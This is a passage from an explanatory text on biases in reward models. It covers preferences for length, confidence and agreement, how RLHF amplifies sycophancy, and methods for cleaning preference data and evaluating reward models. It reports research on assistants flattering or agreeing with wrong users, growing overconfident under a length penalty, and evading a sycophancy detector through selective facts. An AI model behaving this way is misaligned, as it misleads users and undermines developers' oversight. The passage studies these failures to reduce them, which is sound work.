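Developers have since tried to remove the preference for longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four of them recent, on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. Padding doesn't affect whether an answer is right, so an unbiased reward model should pick the padded version over the wrong answer as often as it picks the short one.

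The oldest reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, picked the padded answers much more often than the short ones, and it did no better than chance on the short ones. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have produced a preference for short ones. Annotation guidelines that favour shorter responses, such as HelpSteer3's tie-breaking rule, could have a similar effect.

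Mathematics makes this a clean test, but in ordinary conversation a longer answer often contains more useful content. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, the DeBERTa model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with answer length. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the recent models, the correlation was 0.27. These correlations alone can't show whether a model was rewarding length itself or the additional content.

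Annotators' tastes don't fully explain these biases either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of responses altered to differ in a single feature. The models and people disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for vague wording and for jargon, compared with about 15% for structured formatting. The models favoured vagueness and jargon more than people did, so training may exaggerate a mild taste, perhaps because a network can learn to recognise technical vocabulary more easily than a good explanation.

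### Confidence

Ideally, a reward model that can identify the right answer would score that answer highest when it is stated plainly, followed by the right answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a confident wrong answer. To test whether reward models follow this order, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

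All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores would teach a policy to sound sure whether or not it was right.

In a second test, the researchers labelled each answer's confidence as low, medium or high and checked which label earned the highest score. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" best on questions it could answer and "low" best on those it couldn't. The correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model could answer the question was 0.35 for the best model, between 0.07 and 0.27 for the other three recent ones, and almost zero for DeBERTa.

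A preference for direct answers is reasonable when the answers are right, but it can distort the score when annotators can't tell whether they are. Someone without the time or knowledge to check a claim has to judge it partly by how it sounds, and may choose a response because its tone is confident. Letting annotators search the web, as HelpSteer3 did, should help, although it makes each label slower to collect.

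### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in several deployed assistants and looked for its source in existing preference data. After they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, people were still more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

Recent reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. They measured how often the suggested answer then scored highest. Ideally, that rate would be 0% for wrong suggestions and 100% for correct ones.

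| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The AllenAI model accepted almost all correct suggestions but also most wrong ones, so it relied heavily on the user. Any suggestion seems to have disrupted the DeBERTa model, since even a correct one led it away from the right answer 40% of the time. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline and differ mainly in their starting model, yet their agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%, so the bias depends on more than the preference labels.

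The test used questions with known answers and covered only one form of sycophancy, agreeing with the user's suggestion. It doesn't show how the models would score excessive praise for a poem or support for a bad decision.

### How a tilt in the labels becomes a policy that agrees

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a modest bias in annotators' choices can produce a large change in a policy. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Some possible responses agree with the user, and others correct the mistake.

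The first step concerns the labels. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two correcting ones, says nothing directly about whether annotators prefer agreement. The comparisons that matter have one of each. For an agreeing response $a$ and a correcting response $c$, the annotators' tilt is the average log-odds that $a$ wins:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(a \text{ beats } c)}{1 - P(a \text{ beats } c)}\right]$$

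The average covers pairs of responses that the starting policy might write. If the agreeing response wins 62% of the time in every pair, the tilt is about 0.5.

Averaging log-odds can give a different result from averaging win rates, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the tilt is about −0.09, so the reward model would score agreement lower than correction on average.

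Next comes the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. If Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, the gap equals the tilt. When the fit is imperfect, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gap} \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted win rates on these mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of two percentage points and win rates between 10% and 90%, the subtraction is 0.22. A tilt of 0.5 would therefore still guarantee a gap of at least 0.28.

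In the last step, training amplifies the gap. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its score. Write $b$ for the optimization strength, which is 1 divided by the penalty weight $\beta$ used earlier, so a weaker penalty means a larger $b$. If every agreeing response scores $g$ points more than every correcting one, then

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds of agreeing} \times e^{bg}$$

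Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time and the reward gap is 0.5. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds by 1.65, to 0.71, and the policy agrees 41% of the time. At strength 4, the multiplier is 7.39, the odds rise to 3.17, and the policy agrees 76% of the time. The annotators chose the agreeing response in only 62% of comparisons, so training can make the policy favor agreement more strongly than they did.

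At strength 10 (a penalty weight of 0.1), the same formula gives 98%. Training usually stops short of this theoretical optimum, and the result depends on the scale of the scores, so the figure isn't a forecast for any particular assistant.

The effect also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the mistake. If it does so only 1% of the time, strength 1 raises this to 1.6% and strength 4 to about 7%. The same strength therefore raises agreement by far fewer percentage points when the model reliably answers correctly than when it is uncertain.

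Real scores vary within each group, and strong optimization favours the highest ones. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average. A policy that initially agrees 30% of the time will agree 37% of the time at strength 1 but only 13% at strength 2, because the excellent corrections have started to dominate. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering responses can take over a policy that weaker training would have made more accurate. Best-of-N sampling works in much the same way, since a larger N makes the outcome depend more on the highest scores.

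### Testing the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with the user, using factual questions accompanied by a mistaken belief or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had language models write 64 responses that supported the user's position and 64 that gave the correct answer. They scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

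On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The rate was slightly higher for the challenges than for the suggested answers. The results were similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less prone to the bias.

The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling with a different policy. A larger N made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and more likely to correct the user on the other prompts. This supports the theory's main prediction that the reward gap determines the direction of the change. A public model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with false beliefs more often than the version it started from.

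The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers instructed the models to support the user in one set of responses and to put accuracy first in the other, so the two sets may also have differed in tone. The reward models might have scored the agreeing responses higher for their encouraging, less hedged style. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or emotional intensity. Some questions also had no factual answer, including one about the assistant's favourite colour, for which the user had suggested blue.

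Even so, the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. But the bias can cause problems without affecting every prompt, because training rewards agreement wherever it scores higher than correction. OpenAI later withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was overly flattering, a fault that had several causes.

### When the person who wrote the prompt also judges

Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user for two reasons. Agreement can seem kinder, even to an annotator who knows the user is wrong. Or the annotator may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct.

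If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. An annotator who believes that muscle turns into fat may write that belief into the prompt and then mark down the response that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having prompt writers rate the answers produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than having someone else do it. Their conjecture is a more precise version of the worry that Lambert credited to John Schulman.

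Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. A fair test would have both the author and a stranger judge the same pairs, then compare how often each chose the response that agreed with the author. Comparing two existing datasets wouldn't settle it, because their prompts and annotators would also differ.

In many collection methods, annotators judge answers to their own prompts, which is the situation the conjecture warns about. Meta's interactive annotators do this, as do members of the public who vote on compar:IA and users who click thumbs-up in a chat. Having someone else judge would weaken the effect but not remove it, because many people share the same misconceptions. The person who wrote the prompt also knows better than anyone what they were asking for. They may be the best judge available for a birthday poem, but on questions of fact it probably makes sense to have someone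 else judge, or at least to check the answer independently.

### Cleaning the preference data

One remedy is to remove pairs in which a superficial feature, such as length, makes the preferred response too easy to predict. Nie and colleagues filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji use for this reason in CharacterFlywheel. If one response is three times as long as the other, a reward model can often predict the label from length without learning much about the content. When the responses are similar in length, it has to rely on other differences.

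Filtering limits the difference in length within each pair but doesn't ensure that longer and shorter responses win equally often. If the longer response wins most of the remaining pairs, the reward model can still learn to score longer responses higher, including when the difference in length is much larger than in those pairs. Filtering can also discard useful examples, such as a pair in which the longer answer includes a necessary warning. Meta doesn't report how the reward model performed without this filter, so it's unclear how much the filter contributed.

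The team also tracked stylistic features in the chosen and rejected responses, such as whether a response contained "I feel like" and how many emojis it used. If a feature is much more common among the chosen responses, the reward model may learn to favor it. The team made the same comparison when they used the reward model to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, and they checked the chat model's responses for these features after each stage of training.

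Through this kind of monitoring, the team noticed a jump in emoji use in versions 11 and 12 of the chat model. They changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for the next three versions. The rate came down, but the share of responses with emojis in version 15 was still more than three times as high as in version 1. Developers can only track features they think of. A difference between chosen and rejected responses also doesn't prove bias, since annotators may have had good reason to like emojis in a playful conversation.

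Hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop the policy from using it more. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding one could not directly raise the score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

The researchers blame the conversation history. A language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns, and training can strengthen that tendency. This is plausible, but even with the emojis hidden, the reward model could still have given higher scores to a chatty, excited tone, and responses in that tone tend to contain more emojis. Repeating the experiment with emojis also removed from the policy's prompts would help to separate the two explanations.

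Meta responded by cleaning the prompts too. The chat model had also been overusing expressions such as "OMG" (4.1% of responses) and "mind blown" (3.2%). The team built a tool that removed or reduced repeated phrases in the fine-tuning data and the prompts for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

### Correcting a trained reward model

Developers can also try to remove a bias after training the reward model. Fein and colleagues did this by editing the hidden state from which the model computes its score. To find the part associated with length, they averaged the hidden states of padded answers and subtracted the average for short ones. This gives a direction $p$, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each hidden state $h$:

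$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component and its contribution to the score, while a smaller $\alpha$ removes only part of the component. The method needs a modest set of contrasting examples and no retraining.

The correction worked quite well for length. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on the benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used each corrected model to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

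Confidence was harder to correct, because the confidence directions evidently carried an unjustified preference for confidence in one model and useful information about certainty in the other. Removing them completely raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had started with the best calibration, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it almost unchanged.

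The method failed for agreement with the user. The researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This makes sense, because a good assistant should agree with a user who is right, and a reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of agreement without determining whether the user is right.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty only when a response endorses a false belief:

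$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda A(x, y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, which cancels the gap, so the policy keeps agreeing 30% of the time however strong the optimization is. When scores vary within each group, the penalty depends on the optimization strength, and it is zero if training already makes agreement less likely.

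The proof shows that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but the team didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The penalty is hard to apply. The developer needs to know that the user's belief is false, which may be exactly what the annotators got wrong. The developer also needs a detector that recognises implicit agreement, because a policy could learn to avoid saying "you're right" and instead support the user's view by choosing facts selectively. And the penalty only returns the policy to its starting level of sycophancy, which may already be too high.

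### When a penalty moves the bias elsewhere

Fixing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from its score for every token in the response. They did four runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
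| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

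The researchers describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already scores confident answers higher. This probably explains the rise in confidence, but perhaps not the whole drop in accuracy, because shorter responses also leave less room to work through a question. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

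Biases are often linked in this way. The same team examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the post, the team found that responses siding with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Penalizing length could therefore also encourage agreement, although the training experiment found no clear change in sycophancy.

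Standard benchmarks can miss these shifts because they score a fixed set of responses, while training leads the policy to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical benchmark results, can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, even if the benchmark includes perfect judgments of quality.

One of the re-examined corrections adjusts scores using the overall relationship between length and reward. Across all prompts in a test set, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. The correlation among responses to the same prompt is the one that matters, because reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling compare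 those responses.

The team reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved, but their measurements covered too few other features to rule out a new bias. To check a correction properly, the team recommends applying it to at least two different starting policies, using best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, and then comparing the responses with and without the correction for length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy.

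## Why the prompts and the pairs must be varied

Biases in a reward model often come from the pairs it was trained on, and they are difficult to remove after training. A reward model learns from the differences between the two responses in each pair. If two qualities always appear together in the preferred responses, it is impossible to tell from the labels which one people wanted. The labels also carry no information about a quality that never differs within a pair.

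### When the pairs can't separate length from quality

Suppose annotators compare answers to history questions, and in every pair the preferred answer contains one more correct fact and is 100 words longer. The annotators may not care about length. One reward model gives a point for each correct fact, and another gives a point for each 100 words. Both score the preferred answer 1 point higher in every pair, so they have the same loss, 0.31, and the same held-out accuracy, 100%.

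Both models now score two answers to a new question. One answer contains three correct facts in 100 words, and the other contains one correct fact in 400 words. The first model scores the short answer 2 points higher, while the second scores the long answer 3 points higher.

Training would probably produce something in between. In a simple model that starts with no weight on either quality, each update raises both weights equally, because every pair differs equally in facts and length. With half a point for each fact and each 100 words, the short answer scores 2.0 and the long one 2.5, so the model picks the worse answer. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, but pairs in which the better answer is 100 words shorter would, because their loss is 0.31 for the model that counts facts and 1.31 for the model that counts words.

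Li and colleagues derive a general version of this for their image-and-text reward model, which multiplies fixed features of a response by weights $w$ and adds them up. Let $d$ be the list of differences between the chosen and rejected responses' features, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a penalty on large weights. In simplified form, the best weights satisfy

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-w \cdot d)\, d\big]$$

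The factor $\sigma(-w \cdot d)$ is the probability the model gives to the rejected response winning. The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, with the pairs the model still gets wrong counting most. A feature that is the same in both responses of every pair gets a weight of zero. Most reward models also adjust their features during training, so they follow this rule only roughly.

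The same team found that models trained on pairs with the wrong differences performed badly. They trained one model to score human captions above captions written by a language model for the same images. The two sets of captions differed in accuracy but also in author, length and style. The model scored 36% on a public benchmark, below chance, and in every best-of-N test it picked the caption with more invented details. Another model learned to score an image's caption above a caption for some other image. It got 99% of its training pairs right but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model, partly because it relied on length and style. The pairs that worked differed in a single fact, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" and "two brown horses beside a blue fence".

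The starting model supplies a reward model's knowledge, and the preference pairs determine which parts of that knowledge affect the score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged mathematics better than ones built on Llama models ten times the size, whichever preference data they trained on.

### Prompts, responses and contrasts

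Prompts can vary in topic, language, difficulty and the length of the earlier conversation. If a reward model is trained only on opening questions, its data contains no direct evidence of what makes a good fortieth reply. HelpSteer3 has a similar gap in medicine and law because its annotators skipped questions on those subjects.

Responses can differ in which model wrote them, in style, and in the mistakes they contain. If one careful model writes every response, the reward model's training data may contain no invented quotations or answers that drift off the subject, even though a policy could produce both during reinforcement learning.

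Asking a model for variety isn't a reliable way to get it. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a study of training policies on preference pairs, tried prompting for a deliberately different second response and sampling with more randomness. Both methods lowered response quality, as measured by a reward model, and the researchers concluded that diversity alone does not help. Poor responses are less of a problem when training a reward model, since it has to recognise them. But a dataset full of good answers paired with obviously bad ones would still leave out close comparisons.

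The two responses in a pair can differ a lot or only slightly. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University scored the responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with ten reward models and sorted the pairs by the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. They then divided the pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The two groups with the lowest gaps, where many labels were probably wrong, made the new models worse at predicting preferences. The next two, where the responses were almost equally good, left accuracy at about 50%. The remaining groups all improved accuracy, but the group with the largest gaps was not the best.

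The Fudan team suggest that pairs with a very large gap between the responses contain simple patterns that don't hold elsewhere. For example, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other tries to provide it. Almost any rule that favours refusals gets this pair right, including one that would favour refusing a request for a recipe. A reward model seems to learn the most from pairs with a clear but moderate difference, although a developer also needs some easy pairs to cover serious failures.

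### More prompts or more responses?

A developer can get 36,000 pairs by having annotators rank nine responses to each of 1,000 prompts or compare two responses to each of 36,000 prompts. The second option takes eight times as much reading but covers 36 times as many prompts.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of enlarging the training data for a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4. Adding new prompts improved the model's best-of-N results more than adding new responses to the same prompts. However, about 60% of the data was mathematics and code, and all the responses came from GLM models. Extra responses from one family probably repeat many of the same mistakes, so the experiment may understate the value of responses from unrelated models.

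*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that the variety of problems also mattered for models that score each step of a mathematical solution, and that it mattered more than the number of labelled steps. One well-known dataset for training these models has 800,000 human labels on individual steps, but they cover only 12,000 problems.

Mixing sources also seems to help. Malik's team trained reward models on two open collections of preference pairs. One was better for safety and for recognising answers that stay on the subject, and the other was better for factual accuracy. Training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone, whichever starting model they used. The mixture was larger than either collection, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

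*WorldPM* (2025) provides the best evidence against a simple rule about topics. Wang, Lin and colleagues paired answers to the same question on public forums and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%. It also predicted people's votes between chatbots with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on the whole site.

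A narrow range of topics can teach a fairly general preference, likely because many different people wrote the answers, which vary in clarity, completeness and correctness even when every question is about mathematics. Reddit and Quora cover more subjects, but votes there may depend more on jokes, timing or popularity. The pairs need to vary in whatever separates good answers from bad ones, and the number of topics is only a rough measure of that. Pairs from the mathematics board can't have taught the model much about matters that never come up there, such as how to comfort someone.

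### Where more data did not help

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. They measured the loss on a dozen test sets as training went on, and the results depended on what the test asked for:

| What the test asked for | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting answers with planted errors, or that are off the subject or incomplete | The loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
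| Picking the correct answer in mathematics, code and similar tasks | The largest model improved throughout, the middle one on only some tests and the smallest on none |
| Matching the preferences of people or an AI judge | The loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose |

The researchers suspect a conflict over style. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many crowdworkers and AI judges still favoured longer answers. After the researchers controlled for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally predicted preferences better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Adding training pairs still didn't help, and the researchers leave the reason open. Perhaps forum voters and chatbot users want different things.

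The training record also shows the length problem on a large scale. Early on, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. As the number of training pairs multiplied, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second. The model first relied on length, which fitted most pairs. It learned something better only because the exceptions then produced most of the loss, which relying on length could not reduce.

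Training on forum pairs first can also improve a model later trained on annotators' labels, and this helps most when labels are scarce. With about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, starting from the 7-billion-parameter WorldPM raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 88.0% to 96.4%. With 800,000 pairs from another dataset, the gain was less than a point. At 72 billion parameters and about 100,000 pairs, the average over RewardBench's four categories fell from 93.0% to 92.6%, although scores on harder mathematics and code tests rose. In NVIDIA's work on Nemotron-Cascade, starting from WorldPM similarly gave a slightly lower RewardBench score with 82,000 pairs.

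### Checking the pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and tested whether quantity alone was enough. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, carefully chosen starting set produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the starting set alone. When they checked the pairs first, adding more kept improving the model. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

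The checking began with people. Annotators verified a set of pairs under a detailed protocol, and the team tested the current reward model on them. For each verified pair, they then looked for similar unchecked pairs, and they looked for more of them where the model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the verified label, the number of similar pairs is at most

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

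The brackets mean rounding up. The team added eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples that people had verified. The team repeated this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs.

A second stage used no annotators. The team kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise let language models decide. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it as another check. They trained the final models on 26 million pairs.

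Human checking made the largest difference. In a test of a single cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

In a second test, most of the gain from human labels came from helping annotators check the responses. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses produced labels hardly better than the automatic ones. Their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the team's data samples. The score reached 72.1 when annotators had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they had search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol.

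Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic cleaning methods by their effect on the trained policy. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on four datasets, before and after cleaning, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. Their best method removed any pair whose label disagreed with the preferences of most of six public reward models. The table compares it with two alternatives. One reverses those labels instead of removing the pairs. The other ignores label errors and keeps 6,000 prompts chosen to cover different subjects and tasks.

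| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed | 6,000 varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 7.17 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.68 |

Removing disputed pairs improved results on all four datasets, while reversing their labels made results worse on three. If a committee wrongly disputes a label, reversing it turns a good example into a bad one, whereas removing the pair only loses the good example. The scores came from another reward model, which may favor the same responses as the committee. GPT-4o, a different kind of judge, also rated the policy trained after removal at least as good as the original on 65–77% of prompts.

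The varied prompts beat the full data on three of the four datasets. But choosing 6,000 complex prompts instead did nearly as well, so the benefit may have come from better prompts as much as from greater variety.

Liu and colleagues had more success with reversal. They took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, reversed their labels, and added them to the training data, which raised their best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Their checks started from human-verified examples, so they probably reversed fewer correct labels than Yeh and Li did. They also measured benchmark scores, whereas Yeh and Li measured a trained policy.

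Developers can also get more from each pair by estimating how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* estimated strength from agreement among annotators, and its reward model matched a standard Bradley–Terry model's RewardBench score with about 30% fewer pairs. Estimating strength from the time annotators took to answer worked poorly.

### How Meta selected conversations

A deployed product has far more conversations than annotators can read, and its traffic is very uneven. Nie and colleagues used a three-stage selection procedure for CharacterFlywheel.

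The first stage removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. The second removes near-duplicates, so annotators spend much less time on the many ways of saying "hey, what's up". A small language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The team then groups the embeddings into clusters and drops prompts that lie very close to others.

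The third stage adjusts the mix by sampling separately from different categories. No character may account for more than 3% of conversations, because the reward model might otherwise learn what suits a popular character and apply it to all the others. If one character attracted 15% of traffic, a sample of 100,000 conversations would include at most 3,000 of its chats instead of 15,000. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns, because the opening reply shapes a user's impression of the character. The team also balances region, language, conversation length, prompt quality and difficulty, and purpose, such as role-play or making an image.

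For these categories, Meta matches either the original traffic or a preset target. Matching traffic makes the reward model most accurate on what users do most often, but a language with 1% of traffic then gets only 1% of the annotations. A higher target helps that language at the expense of the others. Meta hasn't published its targets or tested the rules separately, so outsiders can't tell how much each rule contributed.

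Difficulty is hard to measure. A common approach is to look for prompts on which the policy's responses get low reward scores. When Meta tried this for its reinforcement learning prompts, role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times as often as they should have. Longer conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty, because preference training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The team now samples several responses to each prompt and selects prompts on which the scores vary widely.

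### English replies to Hindi speakers

Some users who wrote to Meta's characters in Hindi got replies in English, or Hindi replies with English translations they hadn't asked for. Nie and colleagues traced this partly to the reward model, which favoured English responses to Hindi prompts.

The paper doesn't explain how the reward model came to prefer English replies to Hindi prompts, but a dataset with plenty of Hindi prompts could produce this preference. If both responses in a pair are in English, the label shows nothing about which language to use. If one is in fluent English and the other in clumsy Hindi, annotators may choose the English one for its content, and the reward model can learn to favour English. Balancing the prompts by language fixes neither problem. The reward model needs pairs in which annotators prefer a good Hindi reply to an equally good English one.

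Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. It also built new data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO from failures in live traffic. On a deliberately hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and the share with unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Meta made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the new pairs. A lasting fix probably required a better reward model, since each new round of reinforcement learning would otherwise have pushed the policy back towards English.

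### Testing on unfamiliar prompts

A held-out test set usually has the same gaps as the training data, because both come from the same collection. A reward model that has learned only to prefer longer answers will pass a test in which the longer answer always wins. Developers need pairs from a different source to find out how well a model handles unfamiliar prompts.

The original *RewardBench* (2024) reused many prompts from existing tests and no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real chatbot users and had never been published. Most prompts have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Picking the best of four responses is much harder than choosing between two. A reward model that ranks the good response above any given bad one 90% of the time puts it first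 only 73% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

One set contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the right answers. Scores of 3.0 for "red", 2.6 for "green" and 1.0 for "brown" would pass. If "green" scored 1.2, the order would still be correct, but training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to say "red".

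Some of the leading results from 2025 are below. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are general assistants used as judges, and the others are specialised for evaluating responses.

| Model | Mathematics | Safety | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 77.6 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen, 72B) | 72.7 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
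| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| INF-ORM (Llama, 70B) | 69.9 | 96.4 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 76.5 |

The Skywork version trained with reversed pairs scored 86.5. General assistants have improved a lot since then, so today's ranking is probably different. Most of these models scored lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", possibly because few ordinary preference pairs are decided by such details.

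Researchers still use RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested AI judges on it in June 2026, leaving out the questions with several right answers. Newer benchmarks cover other gaps. *RMGAP* (2026) points out that earlier tests assume everyone prefers the same response. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and each prompt asks for a particular kind of answer. A reward model therefore has to score responses by what the particular user wants instead of applying the same preference to every prompt.

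### Does the benchmark predict the policy?

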